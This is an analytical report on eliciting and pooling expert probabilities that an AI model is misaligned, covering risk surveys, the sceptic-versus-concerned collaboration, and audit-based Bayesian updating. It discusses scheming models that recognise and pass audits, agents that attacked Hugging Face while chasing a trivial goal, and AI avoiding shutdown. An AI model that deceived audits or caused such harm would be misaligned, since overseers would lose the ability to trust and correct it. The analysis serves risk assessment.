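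Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which had underestimated progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

The superforecasters may have done poorly because their usual method, starting from historical rates and making small adjustments, works badly for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this explanation and a less worrying one. Since AI capabilities rise together, the forecasters may have made one large error instead of many separate ones, and might do no worse than usual in future. A handful of correlated results can't show which explanation is right.

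A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, shows how hard it is to judge from single events. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that two mathematicians who had worked on the problem for about a year allege that the company found out about their work and raced to publish first. If the proof holds, the answer to the panel's question is yes, 14 years before the deadline, but one early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low. The dispute over credit matters less than it would if the question had required AI to work alone, because substantial help also counts.

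### From capabilities to misalignment

Suppose two experts both predicted recent progress on benchmarks accurately, but one thinks standard training will nearly always produce aligned models and the other thinks it will often produce schemers. Their equally good records on these seed questions give no reason to prefer either view, and the likelihood ratio between the views stays at 1 however many benchmark questions the analyst adds.

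A good record of forecasting AI capabilities can still justify giving an expert more weight on some parts of the problem. In Carlsmith's argument, such an expert deserves more influence on premise 1, about when people will be able to build advanced systems. The record is much less relevant to premise 3, about how hard it is to build such systems without giving them a tendency to seek power. If each expert had a single weight for the whole argument, a good record on capabilities would also increase their influence on premise 3.

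People who predicted AI progress well plausibly understand the technology better, and so may also be better judges of misalignment. The 2022 tournament offers a rough test of a related idea. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about these risks.

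The two skills may still be related. With only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, the accuracy scores are noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The test also compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right, so even a strong correlation would only have shown which beliefs the good short-term forecasters held.

Good calibration overall can also hide bias in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good general record therefore doesn't prove good judgment about misalignment.

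The most defensible way to use seed questions is to test experts on audits and training experiments, and to apply the resulting weights only to likelihoods and rates of defined behaviour. The analyst has no suitable seed questions for the prior that a particular model is misaligned, so should start by weighting the experts equally.

### How many cases it takes to check a small probability

Suppose an expert gives each of many independent events a probability of 1%, and a critic thinks the right figure is 5%. To decide between them with at most a 5% chance of error, whoever is right, an analyst needs 181 resolved questions. The analyst accepts 1% if fewer than five of the events happen, and 5% otherwise.

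About 60 questions may not be enough to settle whether the true rate is 1% or 5%. If the rate is 5%, the chance of no events in 59 questions is just under 5%. But if the rate is 1%, there is a 45% chance of at least one event, which would leave the dispute open because one event is as strong evidence for 5% as 39 non-events are for 1%.

Telling smaller probabilities apart takes more questions, about 630 for 0.1% and 1%. Fewer are enough when the gap is larger. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, 29 questions will do, because a single event would favour 10% and no events would favour 0.1%. So the hundredfold disagreement about misalignment would be fairly easy to settle if the analyst had 29 comparable models, trained separately by ordinary methods, and knew whether each was misaligned.

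Correlation between events raises these numbers a lot. If each pair of the 181 events had a correlation of only 0.05, the observed rate would be about as informative as the rate from 18 independent events. Questions about AI systems in the same year could easily be this correlated, since many systems share training methods and test designs.

Rare events also make poor seed questions for ranking experts. When the event doesn't happen, everyone who gave it a low probability scores well, including someone who knows nothing about the subject and says 0.1% every time. The same effect helped the no-change algorithm in the tournament.

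### Checks that need no answer

An analyst who doesn't know the truth can still learn something about an expert's judgment by checking whether her probabilities are coherent. Her probability of scheming can't exceed her probability of misalignment, and her probability that an event happens by 2040 can't be lower than her probability that it happens by 2030. Her probabilities should also follow Bayes' rule. If she accepts the prior and pass rates from the earlier audit example, which imply that a model that passed has a 5.5% chance of being misaligned, but she puts that chance at 2%, one of her numbers has to change.

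Fluri and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks* (2023), for tasks where people can't easily verify the answers. But coherence is only a minimum standard. An expert who puts the probability at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both be coherent, so the check catches carelessness and misunderstanding but can't settle a real disagreement.

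The analyst can also check whether experts respond to evidence. A randomly chosen half of the panel could read that a model passed an audit that catches 50% of misaligned models, while the other half reads that the audit catches 10%. As in the earlier example, a 10% prior should fall to about 5.5% in the first group and 9.5% in the second. If both groups answer 5%, the experts are probably reacting to the word "passed" and ignoring the audit's quality.

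A slower version of this check is to repeat a question after the evidence has changed. In 2025 and 2026, the longitudinal panel estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters had generally underestimated AI more than the experts had, so their larger revision is somewhat reassuring. But nobody knows how much they should have revised their estimates, and someone who overreacts to every news story would seem even more responsive.

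Another approach is peer prediction, which rewards experts according to other people's answers instead of the truth. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market in which people forecast one after another until it stops at a random point. The organisers then score most of the earlier forecasts by how well they predicted the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their answer should contain the most information. Under the theory's assumptions, each person does best by being honest if they expect the others to be honest.

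Questions that a later panel will settle need careful scoring too. The longitudinal panel forecasts what its average member will say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 70% of the future panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 20% to do so if it isn't. If the analyst asks her what share of the panel will say "rapid", her best answer is 31.5% when squared errors are penalised and 20% when absolute errors are, and neither figure is her probability of rapid progress.

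For misalignment, the greatest danger of peer prediction is shared error. If all the experts have read the same misleading audit, their answers will predict each other very well. On a divided panel, an expert's score may depend mostly on the last forecaster's camp. Someone who honestly says 50% would score very badly if the last forecaster said 0.1%, and the organisers still wouldn't know which of them was right.

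## Why experts on misalignment divide into camps

Experts on AI risk can give very different answers to the same question. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The writer Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and another quarter said 25% or more. The odds at 25% are 33 times the odds at 1%.

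Some of this spread may come from experts reading the question differently. The rest is real disagreement. To reduce it, an analyst has to find out whether the experts differ about the starting probability or about what the evidence shows.

### What the surveys measured

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the organisers of the AI Impacts survey emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. On the general question about extinction or loss of power, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The results came out in September 2026, but the answers don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

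The Forecasting Research Institute asked its longitudinal panel a different question in May and June 2026. The panelists estimated the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
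|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Merging the two rows into one forecast would require a probability for each speed of progress. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to call progress rapid in 2030, which is not the probability that progress will be rapid. According to a comment below the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute first presented the 23% as a probability and corrected this after criticism.

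The AI Impacts question and the panel's question cover different events. If AI systems took permanent control of every government without killing anyone, that would count only under the AI Impacts question. An attack in which AI-run weapons killed 15% of humanity and the survivors recovered would count only under the panel's question. The general AI Impacts question also has no deadline. Neither figure is a probability of misalignment, because people could cause either disaster by misusing an AI system that does what they tell it.

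People tend to drop these details when they quote the numbers. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". This leaves out loss of power and adds a condition. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that similarly turned the previous survey's median into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

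The 10% figure now refers to at least three different estimates. Two are the AI Impacts median and the panel's median for 2100 if progress is rapid. The third is from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he gives a probability above 10% for human extinction within the next decade. His claim is much stronger than either median, although headlines give the same number for all three.

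Wording affects answers even when the respondents are the same. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts typically gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They typically gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

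Some newer polls use verbal ratings instead of probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. When asked whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. As with "likely" on the cancer committee, "very plausible" could mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another.

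Questions about people's main worries measure something different from their probability estimates. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in an open-ended question. Someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which they see every day. The results of such questions also depend on who sorts the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the team coded thousands of responses by hand and that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

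### Who counts as an expert

Alignment researchers have studied misalignment most closely, but few people devote a career to a problem they consider negligible. The researchers' average estimate therefore partly reflects who chooses to enter the field.

Other machine-learning researchers far outnumber misalignment specialists and know how training works, but many have not thought about misalignment in any detail. According to a second-hand account, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), only 21% of the experts in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown because both help with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or people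 who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

Superforecasters have good records of predicting world events, but they underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, and they usually have no special knowledge of how AI systems work. Safety engineers know how complicated systems fail and how arguments for a system's safety go wrong. But they work with equipment that doesn't try to deceive its inspectors, so their experience may not prepare them for a scheming model. None of the surveys above recruited safety engineers as a group.

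The choice of experts should depend on the question. Machine-learning researchers are well placed to estimate how often a training recipe produces a defined behaviour, and people who have run blind audits are well placed to estimate how often audits catch it. No profession is clearly best placed to estimate the prior probability that a particular model is misaligned, so a panel on that question should include all four professions.

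Experts in other fields may have authority on a different matter, such as how much risk is tolerable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of US leadership in AI. That answer depends as much on their tolerance as on their estimate of the risk. An official who thinks the risk is 0.1% and tolerates none would give the same answer as one who thinks it is 20% and tolerates 10%.

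### Recruitment, employment and shared reading

How an organiser recruits respondents can change their collective estimate more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at an event about AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The wording differed slightly, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

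The AI Impacts survey has a milder version of the problem, because about nine in ten people didn't reply. A reader commenting below Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argues that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. But according to Portfolio, the 2024 survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. If these researchers are more worried than academics, the true median for the field is higher. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

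Interviews with company staff are even more selective. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Many of them worked on safety teams, and people with something to say were the most likely to accept.

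Employment could bias estimates in either direction. Someone with a salary and shares in an AI company has reasons to play down the danger, but a company can also benefit if the public believes its products are immensely powerful. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Beliefs about the risk also affect who stays at these companies. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, while others have resigned because they thought the companies were being reckless. An analyst who invites only current employees will miss the people who left for that reason.

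Shared reading makes a large panel less informative than it looks, because the members' errors become correlated. If the errors of 1,489 respondents had a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair, their average would be about as reliable as the average of ten independent people. Among eleven alignment researchers who have read and discussed the same essays, the correlation could easily be 0.5, which would make their average less reliable than that of two independent people.

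Language models are an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. That range is far narrower than the spread among human experts, but the models learned from much of the same text, so counting them as 241 independent opinions would be a mistake.

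### The adversarial collaboration

If experts disagree because they have never properly considered each other's arguments, a long discussion should help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute.

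The researchers recruited eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. This definition is much narrower than the AI Impacts one and excludes permanent rule by AI over billions of living people.

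| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI becomes the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

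The groups barely converged, and some participants changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The gap is large partly because the researchers recruited people who already disagreed strongly. Hanania describes forecasts from 2022 in which experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 100%. The "camps" may therefore be two ends of a continuous range, with many experts in between.

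Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of the disagreement. The simplest was that the participants were careless, poorly chosen or unable to understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well. But a reader commented below the Forecasting Research Institute's own account that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point on the concerned group's list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

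The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, the participants proposed cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by then and would change their estimates of catastrophe as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

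An answer can be important even if it is expected to narrow the gap only slightly. Suppose both sides give a dangerous finding a 20% chance. The concerned expert's estimate would rise from 20% to 40% if it happened and fall to 15% if it didn't, while the sceptic's would rise from 0.12% to 0.4% or fall to 0.05%. The gap would then be 39.6 or 14.95 points, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 19.88 points, the same as the current gap. The expected gap always stays the same when both sides agree on the chance of each answer and the concerned expert stays above the sceptic, because a rational person's possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is.

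The two groups also tended to choose different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Many sceptics found the theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their minds if they saw the behaviour in the real world. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups.

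Much more evidence supported the explanation that the groups disagree about the long term. Both thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but the sceptics expected humans to remain the dominant force for centuries afterwards. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years and included outcomes such as a 50% fall in population or widespread misery, the groups' median estimates were 30% and 40%, which differ by a factor of only about 1.6 in odds. The sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, and some of them regarded even a 1% risk of catastrophe as very high.

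The longitudinal panel shows something similar for smaller disasters. Its median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and its median expert gave 62%. So superforecasters do not seem to be generally complacent about AI. Their disagreement with concerned experts is mainly about how bad things will get and how soon.

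The remaining explanation was that the groups have different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These starting points can produce very different estimates of the risk even when people agree about the details. Suppose four independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. The risk of catastrophe is 34% if any one failure is enough to cause it, but 0.01% if all four must fail.

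Social influence may matter too. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If they did, people might reasonably infer that their peers had learned something new. But if ten colleagues all raise their estimates after reading about the same incident, someone who treats this as ten separate pieces of evidence will overreact.

### What has happened to the cruxes

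Most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030. The most relevant event so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which is much closer to a real-world demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023.

However, it does not settle the METR crux, which was about capabilities such as autonomous replication and avoiding shutdown. A sceptic who asked for evidence of harmful power-seeking could also point to METR's view that the agents had a different motive. A concerned expert could reply that the agents caused real harm while pursuing a trivial goal, and that an AI system can be dangerous without seeking power for its own sake.

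The concerned participants who lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention might now reconsider. TVW reports that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and has chosen voluntary testing of new models over a strict industry-wide requirement. Governments are paying more attention to AI than in 2023, but the participants were presumably hoping that attention would lead to effective safeguards.

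Some peers have also changed their minds. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This could raise the concerned group's estimates, since they listen to people like him. It would have less effect on sceptics, who are mostly superforecasters and look to other superforecasters.

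Rapid progress in AI capabilities since 2023 has done surprisingly little to resolve the dispute. It counts against forecasts of slow progress, but both groups already thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, and many capability questions were weak cruxes.

### Different priors or different likelihoods

The two groups finished at 20% and 0.12%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. The odds differ by a factor of about 208. Evidence that both sides read alike leaves this factor unchanged, but it can move their probabilities by very different amounts:

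| Likelihood ratio for catastrophe | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% |
| 92 | 96% | 10% |

The sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 92 to reach 10%, and the concerned expert needs a ratio of about 1 to 25 to fall to 1%. Ordinary evidence is much weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and whose estimate would fall to 6.2% if a certain event happened, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, this implies a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 5. In their example for a sceptic, who would rise from 1% to 3.37%, the ratio is about 3.5.

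Two independent events as reassuring as the first would bring the concerned expert from 20% to about 1%. The sceptic would need about four independent events as alarming as the second to reach 10%. So strong evidence could eventually produce agreement, with both close to 0% or both close to 100%.

This works only if both sides read the evidence the same way. Suppose the two experts gave 20% and 0.12% as their priors that a particular model is misaligned. If they accepted the pass rates from the earlier audit example, five independent clean audits would lower the concerned expert's estimate to about 1%. But if she thinks the model probably recognises audits, and so would pass 86% of the time even if misaligned, the same five passes would lower her estimate only to about 13%. Her update would be correct given her assumptions, but the sceptic would still think she was ignoring the evidence.

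When experts disagree about likelihoods, the same evidence can even widen the gap between their estimates. With the invented figures in the earlier table on the Hugging Face attack, a sceptic who thinks the only serious alternative to power-seeking is score-seeking would use a likelihood ratio of 1 and keep her estimate unchanged. A concerned expert who thinks the only serious alternative is misjudgment would use a ratio of 10. If their odds first differed by a factor of 208, they would now differ by a factor of 2,080.

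An analyst should therefore ask both sides for their likelihoods before combining anything, and look for the questions on which they differ most. If two experts disagree about how often a misaligned model would pass an audit, more blind audits could help to settle the matter. If they agree on that and differ only in their priors, more blind audits won't help. (The next section discusses how to combine such estimates.)

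The distinction is less clear for theoretical arguments. An analyst could leave the arguments for AI risk out of the prior and treat them as evidence. Suppose both groups would have estimated 0.12% before hearing the arguments. If the concerned group then gave the arguments a likelihood ratio of 208 and the sceptics gave them a ratio of 1, the groups would arrive at the estimates they gave in 2023. The apparent disagreement about priors could then be a disagreement about how much to trust long chains of reasoning.

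Readers of the institute's account debated this. One argued that people who predict a break with the past must rely on theory, while sceptics can point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another replied that this doesn't make the theory more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The same reader added that alignment researchers have a personal stake in believing their work is important. A third asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects or only on AI.

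An analyst could probably test this by collecting past multi-step arguments about other technologies, removing identifying details, and asking both groups how likely each conclusion was to come true. If the arguments that convinced the concerned group turned out to be right much more often than the other arguments, the sceptics would have a reason to take long arguments about AI more seriously. The institute lists a similar question for future research: whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than people who don't.

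## Combining estimates that are far apart

The concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration finished at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose two experts give these figures as their priors that a particular model is misaligned, and the developer wants a single number. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites evidence that group distributions are more informative and better calibrated than those of individual experts, which is a good reason to combine estimates. But when estimates are this far apart, the combined figure depends heavily on the method the analyst chooses.

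### Three pooling rules

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. With weights w that add up to 1, it is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give about 10.1%.

The *logarithmic pool*, also called the geometric pool, multiplies instead of adding. For a single event, it is the geometric mean of the experts' odds:

pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

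The two experts' odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The *median* is the middle estimate when the estimates are in order. With two experts it equals the average, but on a larger panel the two can differ greatly. The table shows what happens on a panel of eleven when each concerned expert says 20% and each sceptic says 0.12%.

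| Rule | Six sceptics, five concerned | Five sceptics, six concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Median | 0.12% | 20% |

Replacing one sceptic with one concerned expert changes all three results, but it multiplies the median by more than 160. When a panel is split into two camps, the median mainly shows which camp has more seats, although on most panels it sensibly protects against one extreme answer. A real panel would have some estimates in between, so the jump would be smaller, but whoever chooses the panel would still have a lot of influence on the result.

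The linear pool changes little when a low estimate becomes even lower, but the logarithmic pool can fall sharply. If the sceptic said one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the average of the two estimates would still be about 10%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.0016%. On a panel of ten where the other nine say 20%, one such expert would pull the logarithmic pool down to 3.5%. An expert who says zero makes the logarithmic pool zero. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) note in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that critics usually consider this veto a major defect. As with Cooke's method, the analyst and the panel should therefore agree beforehand on a lowest allowed probability.

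The logarithmic pool's result also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose the concerned expert splits her 20% into 18% for scheming and 2% for other misalignment, while the sceptic splits his 0.12% into 0.01% and 0.11%. If the analyst pools the three possibilities (scheming, other misalignment and alignment) and then adds up the first two, the probability of misalignment is about 1.0% instead of 1.7%, although neither expert's overall estimate has changed. The linear pool gives 10.1% either way. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that people therefore can't influence the linear pool's result by adding or removing questions.

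### Shared and private information

Dietrich and List argue that the right rule depends on where the experts' opinions come from. They favour the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. If all the experts read the same file and say 10%, the group has no reason to give a different number.

Pooled estimates can fail to reflect all the evidence when each expert knows something the others don't. In the earlier audit example, a 10% prior fell to 5.5% after one pass and to 3.0% after two independent passes. Suppose two auditors share the 10% prior and each runs one of the audits without hearing about the other. Both report 5.5%, so the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 5.5%, although the two audits together justify 3.0%.

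For private information, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*. When two experts started from the same prior and have since seen independent evidence, it amounts to

pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / prior odds

This gives the correct 3.0% for the auditors. But when the estimates are far apart, the result can depend entirely on the starting point. If our two experts both started at 0.12% and only the concerned one has learned anything since, the formula gives 20%. If both started at 20% and only the sceptic has learned anything, it gives 0.12%. The analyst therefore has to find out what each expert knows that the other doesn't. Panel members who have read the same file and exchanged arguments should know little that the others don't, unless some of them work for the developer and can't share what they have seen.

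Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of making the best use of information. A better argument for it applies if the decision-maker thinks one expert has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. The 10.1% is then the average of 20% and 0.12%, which are equally likely to be the right estimate. This seems to fit camps with incompatible worldviews. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if both experts are interpreting the same evidence with errors that partly cancel out.

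Baccelli and Stewart defend the logarithmic pool's veto when people start from a common prior and then learn facts that rule out some possibilities. Suppose two investigators initially consider power-seeking, score-seeking and misjudgment equally likely explanations of an incident. One then finds proof that it wasn't misjudgment, and the other finds proof that it wasn't power-seeking. Each splits their belief evenly between their two remaining explanations. The logarithmic pool correctly gives score-seeking 100%, whereas the linear pool gives it 50% and leaves 25% on each of the disproved explanations.

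This defence works only if the zeros come from proof, whereas a sceptic who says the probability of misalignment is almost zero is usually expressing confidence in an argument. Baccelli and Stewart also quote the economist Robert Aumann's doubt about pooling in general. He thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are "innate". If the camps differ because of their starting assumptions and have no private information left to exchange, a pooled figure is a compromise rather than a better estimate.

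### Pooling before or after the evidence

Suppose the model is audited, and both experts agree that an aligned model passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one 19% of the time. The likelihood ratio of misaligned to aligned is 1 to 5 for a pass and about 16 to 1 for a failure. The analyst can pool the experts' priors and then update the pooled prior, or have each expert update first and then pool their posteriors.

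| Method | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average the priors, then update | 2.2% | 64% |
| Update each prior, then average | 2.4% | 41% |
| Logarithmic pool, in either order | 0.35% | 22% |

With the linear pool, the order of pooling and updating matters little after a passed audit but a lot after a failed one. Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls when the experts learn a result could exploit this. A developer that wanted a low figure after a failed audit would insist that the experts update before their estimates are pooled.

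The logarithmic pool avoids the problem because its weights add up to 1. With equal weights and a shared likelihood ratio L, the posterior odds pool to

(odds₁ × L)^½ × (odds₂ × L)^½ = (odds₁ × odds₂)^½ × L

which is the pooled prior odds times L. Statisticians call a rule with this property *externally Bayesian*. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, identified the logarithmic pool as the rule that has it under certain mathematical conditions, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, later described the whole family of such rules.

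There may be good reason for the order of averaging and updating to matter, though. The concerned expert gave the failure a probability of about 20% and the sceptic gave it about 5%, so the failure is also evidence about which of them to trust. Averaging first takes this into account, because it gives the same result as averaging their posteriors with the concerned expert's weight raised from 50% to 80%. A decision-maker who thinks one of the two is right should want this shift. The logarithmic pool keeps the weights at 50% however badly one expert predicted the evidence.

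Evans and Guo (2022) also defend the linear pool in *Combining Evidence*. They find that it preserves a consensus about the evidence while other rules do not, and they consider it the most suitable rule for combining priors. Statisticians still disagree about which properties matter most, so a panel should choose its rule and the order of the steps before anyone sees the audit result.

### Pooling priors and likelihoods separately

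The calculations above assume that the experts agree about the audit. If they don't, averaging their priors and likelihoods separately and then applying Bayes' rule can produce a combination of beliefs that no expert holds.

Suppose the concerned expert thinks misaligned models pass 86% of audits because they often recognise them, while the sceptic thinks they pass 50%. Both still think aligned models pass 95%. Averaging the two experts' estimates gives a 10.1% prior and a 68% pass rate for misaligned models, but nobody on the panel believes either figure.

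| Evidence | Average the inputs separately, then update | Average the two posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| Five independent passes | 2.1% | 6.6% |

After five passes, averaging the inputs makes the model look about three times safer than averaging the posteriors, because the expert who takes misalignment seriously also thinks it is hard to detect. She accounts for more than 99% of the panel's combined belief that the model is misaligned, so if it is, it is probably misaligned in the way she has in mind. Averaging the likelihoods still gives half the weight to the sceptic's estimate of how likely a misaligned model is to pass, even though he thinks the model is almost certainly not misaligned.

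The logarithmic pool avoids this problem if the analyst takes the geometric mean of both the odds and the likelihood ratios. Either route then gives about 1.2% after one pass, though that figure still isn't anyone's opinion.

An important advantage of separate pooling is that different people can supply different inputs. Someone who has run twenty blind audits should have more influence on the pass rates than on the prior. If the analyst pools only posteriors, each person's view of audits counts as much as their view of the prior.

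Dietrich and List warn that if an expert's weight differs from one event to another, the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose one expert gives power-seeking, score-seeking and misjudgment probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. An analyst who trusts only the first expert about power-seeking and only the second about the rest would get 60%, 30% and 60%, which add up to 150%. Conditional probabilities avoid this problem, because the probability of a pass given misalignment can take any value whatever the prior is.

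A reasonable compromise is to have audit specialists propose pass rates, let each expert accept or replace them, and pool the resulting posteriors. If the concerned expert replaces the specialists' 50% with 86%, she has to explain why, and the sceptic can see where they disagree.

### How the rules perform on forecasting questions

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that the linear pool, a simple average of the experts' probabilities, often does better than more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. It also describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence, which helps explain why some forecasters prefer it.

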